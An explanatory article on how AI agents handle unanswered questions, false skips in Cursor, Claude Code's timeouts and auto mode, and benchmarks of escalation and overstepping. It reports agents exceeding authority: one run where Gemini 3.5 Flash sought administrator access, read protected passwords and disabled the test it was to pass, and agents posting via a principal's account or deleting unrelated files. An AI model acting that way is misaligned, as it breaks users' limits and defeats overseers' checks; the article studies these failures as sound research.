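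### Cursor's false skips

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a different fault. Its question tool could report that the user had skipped a question when the user had done nothing. A user of version 3.1.15, built in April 2026, described this on Cursor's forum in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. The agent received "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", the same message it received after a real skip.

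The user tested the tool by leaving eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours. All eight ended in a false skip, after delays of 18 minutes to 3 hours and 17 minutes. The same type of question lasted 18 minutes in one run and 2 hours and 20 minutes in another, so the question's length and format didn't explain the difference. An earlier question, left overnight, was skipped after only 44 seconds. In at least one case, the skip arrived while the user was typing an answer, and the answer never reached the agent.

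These measurements come from one person's computer, but Cursor confirmed the bug and explained it. The editor keeps a network connection alive while a question is open. If the connection dropped after sitting idle too long, the editor gave the pending question an empty result, which the software translated into the message for a skip.

That explanation doesn't seem to cover every case. In another forum thread, *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a Cursor representative described the timeout as a default that suited most users and agreed that the agent couldn't tell a timeout from a skip. Some of the false skips may therefore have come from a deliberate timeout, and others from dropped connections.

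The repair took longer than Cursor first thought. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, from June 2026, a representative said that recent builds no longer skipped questions automatically. The user then tested version 3.7.40, and it skipped all three open questions: one untouched, one with a partly typed answer, and one with an option selected but not submitted.

Cursor later announced that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting for a reply, even if the connection drops. It did not add a separate message for timeouts because, it said, a skip could no longer appear unless the user acted. Cursor asked users to test the change, so the evidence that it works is the company's own statement.

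An agent should treat a skip differently from a timeout. A user who clicks "Skip" has seen the question and left the choice to the agent, which for a minor decision comes close to permission, while a timeout gives no permission. Suppose the contract assistant's log contains ten skips, eight of which were timeouts. The assistant would count ten decisions as left to it when its principal had left it only two. It would also count the eight timeouts as replies, which would make the principal seem more responsive than they are.

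Until Cursor fixed the tool, the user who reported the fault had agents note the time before and after each question. If a skip arrived, the agents had to ignore it, ask again in an ordinary message and end their turn. Cursor's representative called this workaround sensible, but it also made agents ignore real skips.

### What software does with an unanswered request

Claude Code and Cursor now wait for a reply by default, but software can respond to silence in several other ways. On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code refuse any action that would otherwise wait for the user's permission, then continue with the rest of its task. This suits unattended work because the agent doesn't stall or gain any authority, though it may try to get the same result another way.

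A program can also keep the question open without keeping the agent running. With Anthropic's toolkit, a developer who expects a long wait can have the program defer the decision, save the session and shut down. When the answer arrives, the agent resumes where it stopped.

The table applies the main responses to the contract, leaving out the time already lost.

| Response to silence | Example | Result for the contract |
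|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Claude Code since version 2.1.200 | Loses 1 per hour until the principal answers |
| Take the selected option | Claude Code with a timeout | 1 or 0, depending on where the cursor was |
| Report a skip | Cursor before version 3.10 | 1, if the assistant then renews on its own judgement |
| Deny the action | Claude Code's setting from November 2026 | 0, because the contract lapses |
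| Escalate | A deputy with authority to decide | 5.2, if the deputy is free |

Reporting a skip gives slightly better results on average than denying the action, but only because the assistant renews without permission. A developer who compared these settings by the number of completed tasks would miss the unauthorized renewals.

The rules that programs use to communicate also affect what an agent can find out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software, lets a connected program ask the user for information. In the June 2025 version, the response can be "accept", "decline" or "cancel" (the user dismissed the request without choosing), but no response indicates that nobody saw the request.

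Until the end of October 2026, Claude Code sessions running on remote computers cancelled some of these requests before the user saw them. The program that sent the request received "cancel" even though the user didn't know about it. Anthropic then added a form that lets the user answer or decline. A fourth response, such as "expired", would let the program send the request again later without overriding a user's choice.

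*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system that coordinates agents that depend on one another's results. The system keeps expired questions separate from answered ones, and an acknowledgement that the recipient has seen a question doesn't count as an answer. When an agent has to wait, the system records the question, who should answer it, how long to wait and what should happen next. Before the wait begins, it also checks that the recipient doesn't need the waiting agent's result first, since the two would then wait for each other forever.

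If time runs out in AutoSwarm, the question remains open. The agent may continue with the gap noted, or the system may alert a supervising agent, which can clarify the question, reassign the work or change the plan. AutoSwarm never treats a missing result as accepted just because time ran out.

Li and colleagues express this as a logical condition. Let a(h) be 1 if result h meets its requirements and has passed review, and 0 otherwise. A task g that needs results h₁ to hₙ can start only if

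a(h₁) ∧ a(h₂) ∧ … ∧ a(hₙ) = 1,

where ∧ means "and". A timeout doesn't change any of these values. For the contract assistant, h could be the principal's approval and g the signing of the renewal. After a timeout, the assistant could go on preparing the papers, but it couldn't sign unless someone with authority removed the requirement for approval.

AutoSwarm did well in tests, but the tests provide little evidence about timeouts. On 117 crafting puzzles from the video game Minecraft, it succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 60.7% for a single agent using the same model. When Li and colleagues removed the supervisors' review of results, success fell to 61.5%. They did not separately remove the rule about expired questions, and the system's supervisors are agents, which don't have working hours as people do. The case for the rule is mainly logical, since an expired wait is no evidence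 that the missing result exists or is correct.

### Whether agents recognise that they need help

These records show what the software did when nobody answered. Controlled tests can also show whether agents ask for help when they need it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks they could normally solve, then created obstacles such as write-protected files. Eight models produced 19,371 runs on 102 tasks with twelve kinds of obstacle. Six kinds required outside help, and the others called for responses such as retrying after a temporary fault, or saving a repair and reporting that the agent couldn't test it.

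For each obstacle, Chen and colleagues defined in advance which observations would show that an agent was stuck. An agent that can't edit a file, for example, should check who owns the file and whether it can change the permissions. If both checks confirm that only an administrator can help, further attempts are pointless. Agents reached this point after an average of about 7.5 steps, out of a maximum of 80.

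When a task required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, but about a third still continued until they ran out of steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by the fifth step but kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access and read protected passwords, and disabled the test it was supposed to pass. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

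Giving agents a tool for escalating to a person cut the share that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share that made unsafe requests after they should have stopped from 3.89% to 0.68%. Even without the tool, agents could end a task by reporting that their work was unverified, so the improvement probably came from an explicit sign that asking for help was acceptable. The tool also led a few agents to hand over tasks they could have finished with another try.

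The tool greatly improved the results of Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it. For Qwen, Chen and colleagues added a separate monitor that watched for the evidence and then prompted a review of the remaining work. In a test on new tasks, the monitor raised Qwen's success rate from 7.6% to 21.8% after the obstacle was removed.

In their requests for help, the agents nearly always named the obstacle and what they needed. But 35.7% of the requests only partly described what the agent had already done and tested, so whoever took over might have to repeat some of it. Escalating ended the run, so the study can't show whether an agent would keep waiting for an answer or go back to looking for workarounds after an hour of silence.

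The agents in these tests could discover their problem from an error message. Missing instructions are harder to notice because nothing fails. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes or obscures three to five essential facts in each programming or database task and gives the agent a tool for asking a simulated person. The tool supplies a fact only if the question is directly about it, so asking "Is there anything else I should know?" doesn't help. This makes the test stricter than counting questions, but as in most such tests, the simulated person is always available.

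*AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom asked for clarification when the limits on what they were allowed to do were unclear, and that they also followed those limits less well. It recommends that users with little time to write instructions state the limits first, then the result they want, then the background. A user should also say whether permission to read a report includes permission to open the records behind it. The study did not test whether this advice works.

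### Acting beyond the principal's authority

An agent that doesn't ask may also do more than its principal authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) turns real cases of this into tests. For each case, the researchers recorded the limits of the principal's assignment, then put agents in a similar situation. In one case, an agent completed its task by posting a reply through its principal's account without authorisation. A test that measured only completion would have counted this as a success.

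The wording of the instructions can make an agent look more careful than it is. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests and checked whether they did anything extra, such as deleting unrelated files or an old backup of passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. Removing the statement raised the rate for other models by about 12 to 17 percentage points.

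Qu and colleagues conclude that agents that read an explicit statement of their limits follow its text instead of working out the limits for themselves. That gives users a reason to write the statement, but testers a reason to omit it from some tests, because real requests often don't include one. The contract assistant might obey "do not sign without approval" and still sign a different supplier's contract that nobody had mentioned.

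*DelegationBench* (2026) had ten models judge 156 scenarios, five times each, and compared their judgements with those of human annotators. It also used 48 matched pairs of scenarios that differed in one relevant feature. A simple keyword rule agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but it responded to the difference in only 9 of the pairs. An agent can therefore agree with people most of the time while missing details that should change its decision.

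The models also asked less often when they were carrying out a task than when they were judging an action someone else proposed. A developer who asks a model "Should an agent check before doing this?" may therefore get an answer that is more cautious than the model's behaviour. A better test is to give the agent the task and the tools it needs in a setting where it can do no harm.

### How much a "yes" shows

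In August 2026, Anthropic stopped sending most permission requests to Claude Code's users by default. In the new "auto mode", a separate program checks each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When Claude Code asks about the user's preferences, it waits as long as the user takes to answer, but its permission requests usually don't reach the user.

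Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly on the grounds that users approved 97% of the old requests. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, so having a person check them too would have added little protection. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

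The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic's data from real use avoid this problem. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision.

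These figures can be used to estimate what a careless approval would be worth to the contract assistant. Suppose its principal approves 97% of good renewals and, like the testers, 86.4% of bad ones. The first figure covers all requests from real users and the second comes from the experiment, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. The expected value of asking and following the answer is

0.7 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.864 × 20 = 1.61.

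That is only 0.61 better than renewing without asking, so the assistant should accept an expected wait of at most about 36 minutes. The limit was six hours for a principal who always answers correctly. If the principal has already answered 50 requests and now refuses only 5% of bad renewals, the limit is about five minutes.

If this principal says "yes", the probability that they want the renewal would rise only from 70% to 72%. A "no" would lower it to 34%, so refusals are much more informative than approvals. But if only the principal can authorise a renewal, the assistant has to ask, however little it expects to learn. Users may give more attention to a single question about a whole plan than to questions about each command, although a rejection rate of 39% doesn't prove that they reject the right plans.

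Some approvals are accidental. In the discussion of Claude Code's timeout, a few users reported that when they clicked the program's window to bring it to the front, the program registered the click as a choice or an approval. These are individual reports, but developers can guard against the problem by making the program ignore clicks just after its window becomes active.

The switch to auto mode also relied on users' silence. Anthropic announced it on 7 August and began it on 14 August. Users who hadn't chosen a setting received a notice in the program, and their new sessions then started in auto mode unless they changed it. The notice and the easy way to opt out meet some of the conditions for treating silence as consent. But a user who was on holiday that week, or who dismissed the notice unread, did not give informed consent.

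### Signs that a waiting policy is failing

Most of these failures leave traces that a developer can look for in an agent's logs.

| Sign | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Answers often arrive soon after the timeout | The timeout is too short for this person or this kind of question |
| People often reverse what the agent did after a timeout | The default is poor, or the estimate behind it is wrong |
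| The log contains skips or approvals from hours when the user was asleep | The software is recording timeouts as choices |
| The agent postpones the same decision again and again | It considers each delay separately and ignores the total |
| Jobs stand idle for hours over minor questions | The agent has no permitted default and no other work to do |
| The user approves almost every request within a second or two | The requests are too frequent or too hard to judge |
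| The agent keeps trying after a clear refusal | It has no accepted way to stop and hand over the task |
| The agent oversteps mainly where its instructions are silent | It is treating the lack of a prohibition as permission |
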